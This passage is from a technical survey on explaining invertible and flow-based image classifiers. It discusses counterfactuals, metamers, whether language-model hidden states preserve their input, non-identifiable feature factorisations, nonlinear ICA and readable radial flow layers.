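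For each training image, their method generates a counterfactual for another class. A teacher, either a person or another program, judges whether the relevant feature has changed. If it has, the new image gets the target class as its label. If only the tag has changed, the new image keeps the original image's label and becomes a counterexample to the classifier's rule. The researchers add these images to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

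They measured accuracy for each class, with and without the misleading cue, and averaged the four results, so a classifier that used only the cue would score 50 per cent. The first four tasks used 1,000 training images and a strong correlation between cue and class.

| Task | Misleading cue | Before | Best other method | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
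| Smiling | copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle | follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The follicle task comes from toxicity tests on rats. Size alone would classify 82 per cent of its 1,507 images correctly, but biologists define follicle types by the layers of cells around the egg. Counterfactuals changed the follicle's size before the correction and these cells afterwards.

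Most of these results depend on an unusually well-informed teacher, a network trained on additional data without the misleading correlation. The competing methods also had an advantage, because they received perfect group labels. On the square task, Bender and colleagues tried two other teachers. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having more images.

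The quality of the counterfactuals mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced SCE, the method used for the main results, with an older method, ACE, accuracy on smiling was almost the same, but the square and cancer classifiers didn't improve at all. This is better evidence that the counterfactuals contain useful information about the classifier than any judgement of how they look. But all the methods compared use diffusion models, so the results don't show how well a flow would do.

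### Diffusion models

A diffusion model can produce counterfactuals without an exact inverse. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the target class. The noise erases details that the model then has to fill in, so more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original image.

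The classifier's gradient is unreliable on noisy images because classifiers normally train on clean ones. The DiME method deals with this, but its computation grows with the square of the number of diffusion steps. DVCE adds an auxiliary classifier, but this also influences the images, so they no longer explain only the classifier in question. A later version of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* reduces this influence and uses large pretrained diffusion models, so the method can be applied to any classifier whose subject matter the diffusion model covers.

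Some recent work uses a flow only to judge whether an image is plausible. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, search an autoencoder's codes for one that changes an ordinary classifier's decision, stays close to the original and has a high density under a flow for the target class. On digits, their counterfactuals had a higher density than those of two competing methods. On faces, the competing method REVISE produced the counterfactuals with the highest density, but they were by far the least realistic, with an FID of 443 compared with 124 for the flow-based method. A flow's density can thus be a poor guide to realism even when the flow works on compressed codes instead of pixels. Lenkiewicz and colleagues leave a comparison with diffusion models to future work.

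*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a flow on how far a group of classifiers agree, and a single setting determines how much agreement a counterfactual needs. This makes the counterfactual more likely to still work after someone retrains the classifier. But the more classifiers have to agree, the less the counterfactual reveals about what is peculiar to any one of them.

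## Does recovering the whole input show what the classifier used?

An invertible network's features determine the whole image, including the parts that have no effect on the classification. If we run the network backwards from an image's features, we get the same image whether the classifier relied on a dog's face, the grass behind it or a watermark in the corner. To find out what the classifier used, we have to examine how its classification head uses the features.

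### Counting the directions that the head ignores

Suppose the feature space has d dimensions and the head computes K logits, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Adding a vector n to the features leaves the logit of class k unchanged if wₖ · n = 0, where wₖ is the vector of weights for that class. To leave every logit unchanged, n must satisfy K such equations, each of which removes at most one dimension from the possible choices of n. At least d − K independent directions therefore have no effect on any logit.

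A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 features. With 1,000 classes, at least 149,528 directions in feature space, or 99.3 per cent, have no effect on the logits. At least one more has no effect on the class probabilities, because they don't change when every logit rises by the same amount. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) calls the directions that don't affect the head's output its "invisible subspace". Two feature vectors that differ only within this subspace get identical probabilities, however far apart they are.

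For example, a classifier with three features and two classes could have the logits z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The features (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 100) both give logits of 3 and −1. The features (6, 2, 0) give logits of 8 and 4 but the same probabilities, because z₁ adds equally to both logits and only z₂ affects the decision.

An ImageNet classifier can depend on every pixel even though 99.3 per cent of the directions in feature space are free, because a single feature can depend on the whole image. If the head used only one feature, and that feature were the sum of all the pixels, nearly every direction in feature space would be free, but changing any pixel would still change the score.

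Ordinary networks have just as many free directions. At any image, at least 149,528 independent small pixel changes leave all 1,000 logits the same, to a first approximation. But these directions usually differ from one image to the next, so one can follow them only in small steps. In an invertible classifier with a linear head, the free directions are the same everywhere in feature space, and the inverse turns a step of any length along them into an image. Sixt and colleagues use this property to create images with the same score.

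A classifier can ignore most directions without being flawed, but it is a problem if a step along an ignored direction can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

### Keeping the logits and replacing everything else

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network without a final weighted sum. Its classifier uses a fixed set of features, one per class, directly as the logits and ignores all the others. The network misclassified 29.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18 and 24.7 per cent for ResNet-50.

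To test what the logits leave out, they computed the features of two images, combined the logits of the first with the remaining features of the second, and inverted the result to get a new image, which they call a metamer. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer. Here, the new image and the first image look different to people, but the classifier gives them the same logits.

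The two-number network from the discussion of counterfactuals, with z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ + x₁² and the logit z₂ − 1, illustrates the procedure. The input (1, 2) has the features (1, 3) and the logit 2. The input (3, −9) has the features (3, 0) and the logit −1, so the network assigns it to the other class. If we combine z₂ from the first input with z₁ from the second, we get the features (3, 3), which the inverse turns into the input (3, −6). This input is much closer to the second original than to the first, but its logit is 2, the same as the first's.

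With real images too, both handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, the metamers looked like the images that had supplied the remaining features. An ImageNet metamer could clearly show an object of one class while the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as a photograph from another class.

In real images the logits and the other features vary together, so the combination in a metamer would rarely or never occur naturally. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the classifier makes such mistakes on ordinary photographs, but it does show that the logits contain only a small part of what people use to tell the classes apart.

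When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on only the features that their digit network's head ignored, it was more accurate than the network's own logits. The network had in effect encoded the digit twice, and the head used only one version. An exact reconstruction contains both versions, so it doesn't show which one the head used.

They also tested a problem where the right rule is known. The data were points in 100 dimensions that lay on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 10. The network classified every point correctly, but the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, while keeping the prediction the same, by changing only the ignored features. The network had therefore not learned to measure the distance from the centre.

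Invertibility made this failure easy to find but did not cause it. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same problem in an ordinary ResNet-152 by searching for images that gave it the logits of a different picture. The search matched the logits only approximately, whereas the invertible network matched them exactly in a single backward pass.

### There is no single picture of what the head used

We can't invert only the part of the features that the head uses, because the inverse needs a complete feature vector. We also have to choose values for the features the head ignores. In the two-number example, the head uses only z₂ = 3, so the inputs (1, 2) and (3, −6) represent the same logit equally well.

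Other ways of choosing the remaining values give very different images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which Feather and colleagues searched for images that matched an ordinary network's activations at a chosen layer. People could often recognize images matched at early layers, but images matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them into 16 classes at close to chance accuracy. Jacobsen and colleagues' metamers looked natural because most of their features came from a real image.

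Some of what a network ignores is specific to that network. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), people are better at recognizing a model's metamers when other models can recognize them too. Images generated to match several networks at once are also more recognizable.

### Moving the class information into the logits

Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the standard training loss, which rewards the logits for predicting the label. Once one cue is enough to do this on the training images, the loss gives the network little reason to use others. They therefore propose a loss that also penalizes class information in the ignored features:

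loss = −log p(y | logits) + log p(y | other features)

The first probability is the one the network gives to the correct class y. The second comes from a separate classifier that sees only the other features. Training adjusts this classifier to predict the class as well as it can, and adjusts the network to make that prediction difficult.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. The loss is 0 if the separate classifier also gives it 0.9, and falls to −2.20 if that classifier can only guess among ten classes, giving it a probability of 0.1. An invertible network cannot delete the class information, so it has to move the information into the logits or encode it in a form that the separate classifier can't use. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on this classifier being good enough. They also add a normalizing-flow term to make training more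 stable.

After training with the new loss, changing the ignored features of a digit changed its style but not which digit it was. The researchers then tested the loss on digits with a misleading cue. In one version, the position of a single white pixel gave away the class during training, and the test images lacked the pixel. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. All the networks made almost no errors while the cue was reliable. Without it, their error rates were:

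| Cue | ResNet, standard loss | Invertible network, standard loss | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 38 percentage points over the ResNet, but the new loss improves on the standard loss in the same invertible network by 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. The remaining errors are large, so the network still relied heavily on the cues.

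Making a classifier robust to small changes doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to keep their decision under small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep it even when a small change altered the true class. But Feather and colleagues found that similar training made metamers more recognizable to people. The two results are compatible because a network can respond to more of what people see and still be too insensitive to small changes that alter the class.

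### Why language models don't lose their input

Language models are a useful extreme case, because even their outputs may determine the whole input. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers transformers that read text from left to right, with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length. It concerns the hidden state at the last position, a list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The theorem assumes that the initial parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps of size less than 1, and that every component is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness). The smoother units in many language models are real-analytic, but rectified units aren't.

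The proof treats the hidden state as a function of the parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two texts produce the states θ and θ². The states are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a θ drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either value. The same reasoning works for a full model because the difference between two real-analytic functions is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero.

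To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give the two texts different states. If the texts differ at the last position, the model can pass on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the token from the first place where they differ. Since there are only finitely many pairs of texts, the probability that any pair collides is still zero. It stays zero during training because a gradient step can stretch or squeeze the distribution of parameters but, apart from exceptions of probability zero, cannot flatten it onto the set where collisions occur.

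The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are. In the one-parameter example, θ = 1.000001 avoids a collision, but the two states differ by only about a millionth. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances in trained models. They compared 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as distances below 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten texts with the closest states, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

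The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or when the activations were rounded to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the models' weights instead of the activations.

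### Does this make language models interpretable?

An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof from hidden states to the model's output probabilities. In theory, the next-token probabilities almost surely determine the entire preceding text. An image classifier's logits can't determine the image because images, unlike texts, fill a continuous space with far more dimensions than there are logits.

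An output can determine the text without showing which words mattered. For example, a program could score a review by counting the word "good" and adding a tiny number, less than a billionth, that is different for every possible text. The score identifies the review exactly, even though almost all of it comes from the count of one word.

An image classifier's outputs can also contain information that has little to do with its task. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that one can often predict the number or colour of background objects from the highest final logits. The two highest logits reveal little, but a moderately larger set reveals much more.

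Nikolaou and colleagues write that the result gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses", which is a more limited claim than that their models are interpretable. A probe is a small model used to predict some property of the text from the hidden state. The result is useful because it rules out one explanation for a failed probe, that the hidden state lacks the information. But it also makes a successful probe weaker evidence, because a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the text and compute the property itself.

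Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a similar point about causal analyses. Researchers often test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by matching its hidden states to the algorithm's variables. They replace the part of a hidden state that supposedly represents one variable with the same part of the hidden state for another input, then check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The paper shows that if the hidden states preserve the input, and a few other conditions hold, a complicated enough matching can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm.

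They demonstrated this with language models with random parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The untrained models couldn't do this, but they passed the causal test 100 per cent of the time when the matching was flexible. This problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only linear matchings. So preserving the whole input isn't enough to make a causal analysis informative. Researchers also need to justify their assumptions about how the network encodes information.

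Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, compared identifying a text with predicting from it. At a middle layer, Bell found the 128 directions in which small changes affect the prediction most. Across ten models, the distances between texts along these directions were about as large as expected for 128 random directions. The differences between texts were therefore not concentrated in the directions that most affect the prediction.

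Even sensitivity is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. In Mistral-7B, removing those 128 directions hardly changed the predictions, while keeping only those directions ruined the predictions. GPT-2 models showed the reverse pattern. Bell warns that the estimated directions were not stable for the larger models, so the details are less certain than the general contrast.

### What counts as recovering the input?

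Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, defines a model as invertible in practice if someone can find and run an inverse with a reasonable amount of computation, which he limits to about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor. He distinguishes this meaning from both the exact inverse of an unpadded image classifier and the weaker property that Nikolaou and colleagues proved.

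Language models do poorly by this definition. Badger trained decoders to reconstruct a text from a model's last hidden state alone. For three pretrained models, the decoders recovered 35 to 40 per cent of the tokens in texts of 16 tokens, but only 5 to 6 per cent in texts of 512. In a separate comparison at 512 tokens, decoders recovered about 5 per cent from small models trained to predict the next token, barely more than from untrained ones. When Badger trained the model to preserve the text, a decoder recovered up to 77 per cent. He concludes that ordinary language models' hidden states contain relatively little information about their input.

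The low scores are compatible with the theorem. Every text can produce a different hidden state even if the differences are too small or too complex for a decoder to learn. The scores show that this information was hard to extract, but they don't show that it was absent.

Recovery is much easier with the hidden states at every position, because each state is then used to find only one more token, given the tokens before it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, taking 28 seconds per text on average. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

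*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* uses a slower search that chooses tokens only at the end. With enough computation, it recovered 97.5 per cent of ten-token texts from GPT-2 exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token. Its errors were mainly on common function words, because many other tokens have similar embeddings. It recovered words with more content almost perfectly. How easily an algorithm recovers a word therefore depends partly on how many other tokens have similar embeddings, which may have nothing to do with how much the word affected the prediction.

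### Inverting ordinary vision networks

When a network discards information, an inversion method has to fill in what is missing. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) reconstruct images from the features of five recent vision networks, including ConvNeXt and DINOv3. A method trained to minimize the average pixel error produces a blurred average of all the images that share the features. Their method instead estimates the average and the uncertainty around it, then uses a generative model to add plausible details. The results are sharper, but some of the detail comes from the generative model. This suits their goal of producing images that people and other programs can use, but it would be misleading in an explanation.

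Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, produces a picture for each channel in a network's last layers. The method passes the channel's activations backwards using the network's own derivatives, and learns only how to rescale the signals along the way. Individual channels retained much of the whole scene, including the background, rather than just a single part of an object, such as a beak.

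Shu then combined the channels using the weights that the head gives them for the predicted class. The channels with positive weights together showed both the object and the background, and so did those with negative weights. When Shu added the two groups, most of the background cancelled and the object remained. Suppose one channel has the value 3 on the object and 1 on the background, another has 1 on both, and their weights are 1 and −1. Their weighted sum is 2 on the object and 0 on the background. Someone who looked at either channel alone might conclude that the classifier relied on the background, although the background had no effect on the weighted sum.

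These pictures may overstate how much of the scene a channel contains. The method computes its derivatives at the original image, which can add some of that image's structure to the pictures, and it fits its rescaling to reproduce the same image. Shu ran several controls and removed channels to see how the predictions changed, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the pictures alone.

*From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) separates the two kinds of evidence more strictly. One procedure makes a picture of a group of features. Another changes those features inside the network and measures the effect on the decision, which shows whether the network used them. In all 48 settings tested, removing the groups that contributed most to the predicted class reduced its lead over other classes more than removing random groups did.

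*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, also by Shu (2026), warns that readable patterns "cannot be equated automatically with causal sensitivity" and treats inversion only as a source of hypotheses. Shu tested how much changing the background texture of images affected a vision transformer's preference between two classes. Weakening the response of one group of 384 units made the background matter more for one pair of classes and less for another. Weakening a second group had the opposite effects. The changes were tiny, at most 0.0004 in the logit, but they were measured on images not used to choose the groups. The same units can therefore increase or reduce the background's influence depending on which classes are compared, and a picture of what the units contain would look the same in both cases.

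## Do the directions in the feature space have a meaning of their own?

Counterfactuals from invertible classifiers depend on distances and directions in feature space. But the same classifier can be split into a feature map and a head in many ways, each with its own distances and directions. Two of these versions can have matching scores on every input and still produce different counterfactuals.

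### One classifier, many factorisations

Suppose a classifier computes the features z and the logit w · z. We can pick any invertible matrix A and use the features u = Az instead, as long as we also replace the head's weights with

v = A⁻ᵀw

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns exchanged. Then v · u equals w · z for every input, because A cancels. The new feature map is still invertible, since we can undo A and then run the old inverse. Each such pair of feature map and head is a factorisation of the classifier, and nobody who sees only inputs and scores can tell the factorisations apart.

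If A is a rotation, the weight vector rotates with the features, so the shortest step to the boundary leads to the same input as before. But the meaning of each axis changes. If z₁ stood for the width of a handwritten digit and z₂ for its slant, a 45-degree rotation would make each new feature a mixture of the two. The rotation therefore affects how someone interprets individual features, but not the counterfactuals.

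A shear, which slides points parallel to an axis, does change the counterfactual. In the parabola example, with z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ + x₁² and the logit z₂ − 1, the input (1, 2) had the boundary counterfactual (1, 0). Let the new features be

u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₁ + z₂

The head's weights become (−1, 1), and the logit is −u₁ + u₂ − 1, which is still z₂ − 1. The input (1, 2) now has the features (1, 4), and its logit is still 2. The squared length of the weight vector is 2, so reaching the boundary takes a = −1, which moves the features to (2, 3). To invert them, we read off z₁ = 2, subtract it from 3 to get z₂ = 1, and subtract 2² from z₂ to get x₂ = −3. The counterfactual is (2, −3).

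Other shears give other answers:

| Second feature | Weights of the head | Boundary counterfactual of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| z₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| z₂ + z₁ | (−1, 1) | (2, −3) |
| z₂ − z₁ | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| z₂ − 0.4z₁ | (0.4, 1) | (0.31, 0.90) |

All four classifiers agree on every input, but someone who saw only their counterfactuals would draw different conclusions. The original counterfactual suggests that x₁ doesn't matter, the next that increasing x₁ helps change the classification, and the last two that decreasing it does. The last is also the boundary point closest to (1, 2) in input space.

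In the original coordinates, the step runs along (AᵀA)⁻¹w. If A can be any invertible matrix, the step can point in any direction that changes the logit. So for a given photograph, every image with the target score is the counterfactual under some factorisation.

ECINN avoids this problem because it moves along the difference between the average features of two classes, and a shear changes the averages in the same way it changes the features. The step therefore leads to the same image under every linear factorisation.

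### Does the network's own factorisation settle the matter?

The best reply is that a trained network has only one factorisation, the one it computes. Two programs can return the same results by different steps, and an account of how one works needn't fit the other. On this view, the sheared classifier is a different network, so it is no surprise that its explanations differ.

That is a fair defence of explanations that describe the network's internal steps. But people usually read a counterfactual as a statement about inputs and decisions: if the image had looked like this, the classifier would have decided differently. Any such statement is true of all four classifiers in the table or of none. The factorisation only determines which of many true statements the method selects, and a viewer can't tell that the method has made a selection.

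Training can also narrow the choice of factorisation. If the head is linear and the loss depends only on the logits, every factorisation has the same loss. Flow training is stricter because the features must follow a standard Gaussian, so they must be uncorrelated and each have variance 1. After the shear above, u₂ has variance 2 and correlates with u₁. The average of ½‖u‖² rises from 1 to 1.5, and the volume correction doesn't offset this because a shear preserves area. The sheared flow's loss is therefore half a nat higher. In general, a linear map preserves a standard Gaussian only if it is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and rotations don't change the counterfactual.

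So if a flow fits its data well, linear changes of the features are harmless to counterfactuals, but they still leave the individual axes without a fixed meaning. Statisticians have known this for decades as the problem of factor rotation, according to Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. A simple model that isn't identifiable draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ and outputs heads if the number isn't negative. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = σ = 1 from μ = σ = 2. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the estimated quantities of a model that isn't identifiable.

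### Nonlinear changes that training cannot detect

Flow training rules out shears, but many nonlinear maps also preserve a Gaussian. For example, suppose a flow classifier has three features and class means at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), so that only z₁ affects the decision. A second classifier could keep z₁ and rotate the pair (z₂, z₃) anticlockwise by 90 degrees times z₁. Within each class, the pair follows a round Gaussian, which is unchanged by any rotation, and rotation preserves volume. The two classifiers therefore assign the same density and class probabilities to every image, so their total loss is the same however the flow and classification losses are weighted.

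Their counterfactuals still differ. Suppose an image has the features (1, 2, 0), and we move it to the other class by changing the first feature to −1. The original classifier gives (−1, 2, 0). The second classifier rotates the last two features a quarter turn anticlockwise when the first feature is 1, so the image's features are (1, 0, 2), and the step changes them to (−1, 0, 2). When the first feature is −1, the rotation is a quarter turn clockwise, so we undo it by rotating (0, 2) anticlockwise, which gives (−2, 0). In the original coordinates, the counterfactual is (−1, −2, 0).

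If z₂ were the brightness of the background, one classifier would show the object changing in front of a bright background, and the other would also darken the background, even though the background affects neither classifier's decision. ECINN has the same problem, because the rotated pair still averages zero in both classes, so ECINN's step again changes only the first feature.

A real network may never learn such a twist, because its architecture and training may favour simpler maps. Hvilshøj and colleagues rely on the observation that moving in certain directions in a well-trained invertible network's feature space changes the image in meaningful ways. That may often be true, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. One could test how much the missing guarantee matters by training the same flow classifier several times from different random starting points and comparing the counterfactuals for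 the same images.

### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) addresses the general version of this problem. It tries to recover hidden, statistically independent quantities from data that mix them. If the mixing is linear and at most one of the hidden quantities is Gaussian, ICA can recover them except for their order and scale. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible map, there are always infinitely many solutions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999).

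Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why with a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights. We can keep height and replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together determine the weight. We could also have kept weight and replaced height with a percentile, or started from a mixture of the two. Each choice gives a pair of independent quantities from which we can recover the data exactly, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair.

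Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about disentanglement, the goal of having each feature represent one aspect of the data. For any set of two or more independent features, infinitely many invertible maps keep the features' distribution the same but make each new feature depend on all the old ones at almost every point. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the original features from the new ones.

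They also trained more than 12,000 models to see whether this matters in practice, using six methods, seven data sets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the training settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. These models were variational autoencoders, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the features of flows vary, but the theorem does apply to flows. Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit, but the method then has to make assumptions about that structure.

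### What class labels determine

Labels are one source of extra information, and flow classifiers already use them. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, worked out when labels, or another observed variable such as the time of a measurement, are enough to recover the hidden features. The main step of their proof compares the log-density of the same image under two classes, so that the volume correction cancels. For the usual flow classifier with unit variances, this leaves

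log p(x | y) − log p(x | k) = (μ_y − μ_k) · z + constant

The data determine the left side, so any two flows that fit the data perfectly must agree on the right side, which is the difference between two logits. Class labels therefore determine only the part of the features that the classifier uses to decide. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they leave at least 3,063 of the 3,072 directions undetermined. More classes would help only up to a point, because rotations remain possible whenever the Gaussians differ only in their means, as Khemakhem and colleagues proved.

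The features can no longer be rotated if each class also has its own variance for each feature. The difference between two log-densities then contains the square of each feature as well as the feature itself, and a rotation would introduce products such as z₁z₂, which the model doesn't allow. Since each feature now contributes two unknowns, the theorem requires 2n + 1 classes to determine n features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be enough for 499 features, but an ImageNet flow has 150,528.

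Khemakhem and colleagues tested the theory on artificial time series with five hidden variables and 40 labelled segments. The variables their method recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that didn't use the segment labels failed to recover them. Their method is a variational autoencoder, but the theory also covers flows. *Identifying through Flows for Recovering Latent Representations* (2019) applies it to a flow trained directly by maximum likelihood.

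### GIN and the 22 variables of handwriting

In *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020) built an invertible network around this theory. Each class has its own mean and variance for every feature. The logarithms of the scale factors in each affine coupling layer must add up to zero, so a layer can stretch some values only by shrinking others. Because the network preserves volume, a feature's standard deviation indicates how much it contributes to the image, much as in principal component analysis.

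If the hidden variables are Gaussian within each class and the theory's conditions hold, GIN provably recovers each of them up to order, shift and scale. The number of hidden variables needn't be known in advance, because the remaining features contain only noise that doesn't depend on the class.

To test this, they generated points in five classes from two informative variables and eight noise variables, then mixed the variables with a random invertible network. GIN found the two informative variables and identified the other eight as noise. It did about as well with three classes, although the theorem requires five, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

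Recovery failed when the classes overlapped too little. GIN then tended to split one true variable into two or more, because it failed to match that variable across classes. More data helped if the gaps between classes weren't too large. The need for overlap is a problem for a classifier, which works best when the classes are far apart. The class-specific variances are also a problem, because they curve the boundaries between classes, and the simple counterfactual formula works only with flat ones.

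Sorrenson and colleagues then trained GIN on 240,000 images of handwritten digits. Varying one feature at a time visibly changed the images for the 22 features with the largest standard deviations, with an abrupt cutoff after the 22nd. Eight of the 22 affect all digits and control properties such as slant, line thickness, height, and, separately, the widths of the upper and lower halves. The other 14 are local, such as one that changes only the lower right stroke of a 2.

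This is the best evidence in this line of work that the axes of a flow can have readable meanings. An earlier flow for handwritten digits, which received the label in a different way, had also learned meaningful variables, but Sorrenson and colleagues report that these variables were rotated away from the axes. The theory guarantees only four variables for ten labels, so it doesn't explain why GIN found 22. The researchers judged the meanings by looking at the images, and some features, such as width and slant, were still mixed. The model also generated no sevens with a crossbar, although about 5 per cent of the sevens in the data have one. Sorrenson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method will scale to larger problems.

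Even if recovery succeeded completely, it would leave the scale of each feature open, and the choice of scale affects which step is the shortest way to change the logit by a given amount. With the logit z₁ + z₂, the shortest step changes both features equally. If we double the numbers that represent z₁, the shortest step changes z₂ four times as much as z₁, measured in the original units. Giving every feature the same overall variance would settle the scale, but only by convention.

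### Restricting the map instead

Another way to get a unique answer is to allow fewer maps. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares several restrictions. Requiring maps to preserve volume is not enough to make the answer unique, even when the distribution of the hidden variables is known, because one can still rotate points near a centre of the feature space further than distant points without changing any volume. This matters for classifiers made of additive coupling layers, which always preserve volume.

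If the map from hidden variables to data is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles, the hidden variables are determined up to order, sign, shift and a common scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. But in three or more dimensions, the only conformal maps between spaces of the same dimension are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and inversion in a sphere. An image classifier restricted to these maps could learn very little. A flow's features are also Gaussian, so they don't meet the condition on the hidden variables.

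*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that hidden variables can be identified without labels if there are restrictions on which of them influence which observed variables. If the map also preserves volume, the paper's conditions determine the hidden variables except for their order, shift and scale. It is doubtful that images meet such sparsity conditions when the observed variables are pixels, since a change of slant or lighting affects nearly all of them.

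The alternative is to use more detailed labels. In *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025), each hidden variable has its own observed variable that contains everything needed to predict it. As with using image pairs to define concepts, people supply the meanings instead of hoping that training will find them. Another problem is that the main theorems on auxiliary variables describe what happens as the data grow without limit, and don't show how many examples are enough (*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, 2026).

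### Layers that people can read

A different proposal is to make the map itself readable, so that people can follow how it produces the features. In the 2026 paper on analytic bijections, Gerdes and Cheng introduce radial flows, whose layers each have a centre c and move every point towards it or away from it:

new point = c + f(r) · (x − c)/r

Here r is the distance from x to the centre, and f is an increasing function given by a formula. Unlike a coupling layer, the simplest radial layer contains no neural network. Training sets the formula's few parameters directly, and a plot of f shows everything the layer does. f can also depend on the angle, through a short sum of sines and cosines, so that the layer treats directions differently.

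A single radial layer with 49 parameters produced concentric circles when fitted to a two-dimensional spiral, but with 319 parameters it reproduced the spiral well. A larger version of the layer fitted the spiral better than an affine coupling flow with roughly a thousand times as many parameters. A stack of radial layers with about 1,600 parameters reproduced five round clusters arranged in a circle more cleanly than a coupling flow with 2.3 million.

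These examples suit the method because their shapes are organised around a centre. A radial layer can move points only along rays from its centre, so complicated data require many layers with different centres. Gerdes and Cheng expect that the number of layers needed may grow unfavourably with the dimension, and write that radial flows "remain limited to low dimensions".

For larger problems, they used their formulas inside coupling layers. On CIFAR-10, replacing the affine step improved the flow from 3.49 to about 3.36 bits per number, although their version also differed from the original in other small ways. On a physics model with 400 variables, a standard measure of sample quality rose from 32 to 40 per cent. In both cases, neural networks compute the numbers in each formula anew for every input, so a person who reads the curve still can't tell why it has that shape.

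Readable layers also don't make the features unique. The twist that darkened the background in the three-feature example is a one-line formula. A person could understand it fully and still have no reason to prefer the twisted features to the original ones.

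## Do people understand a classifier better with these explanations?

Viewers can learn nothing about a classifier from a counterfactual, or learn something false, even if the counterfactual has exactly the intended score. Testing what they learn requires an experiment with people, which is slow and expensive, so researchers often rely on automatic metrics instead.

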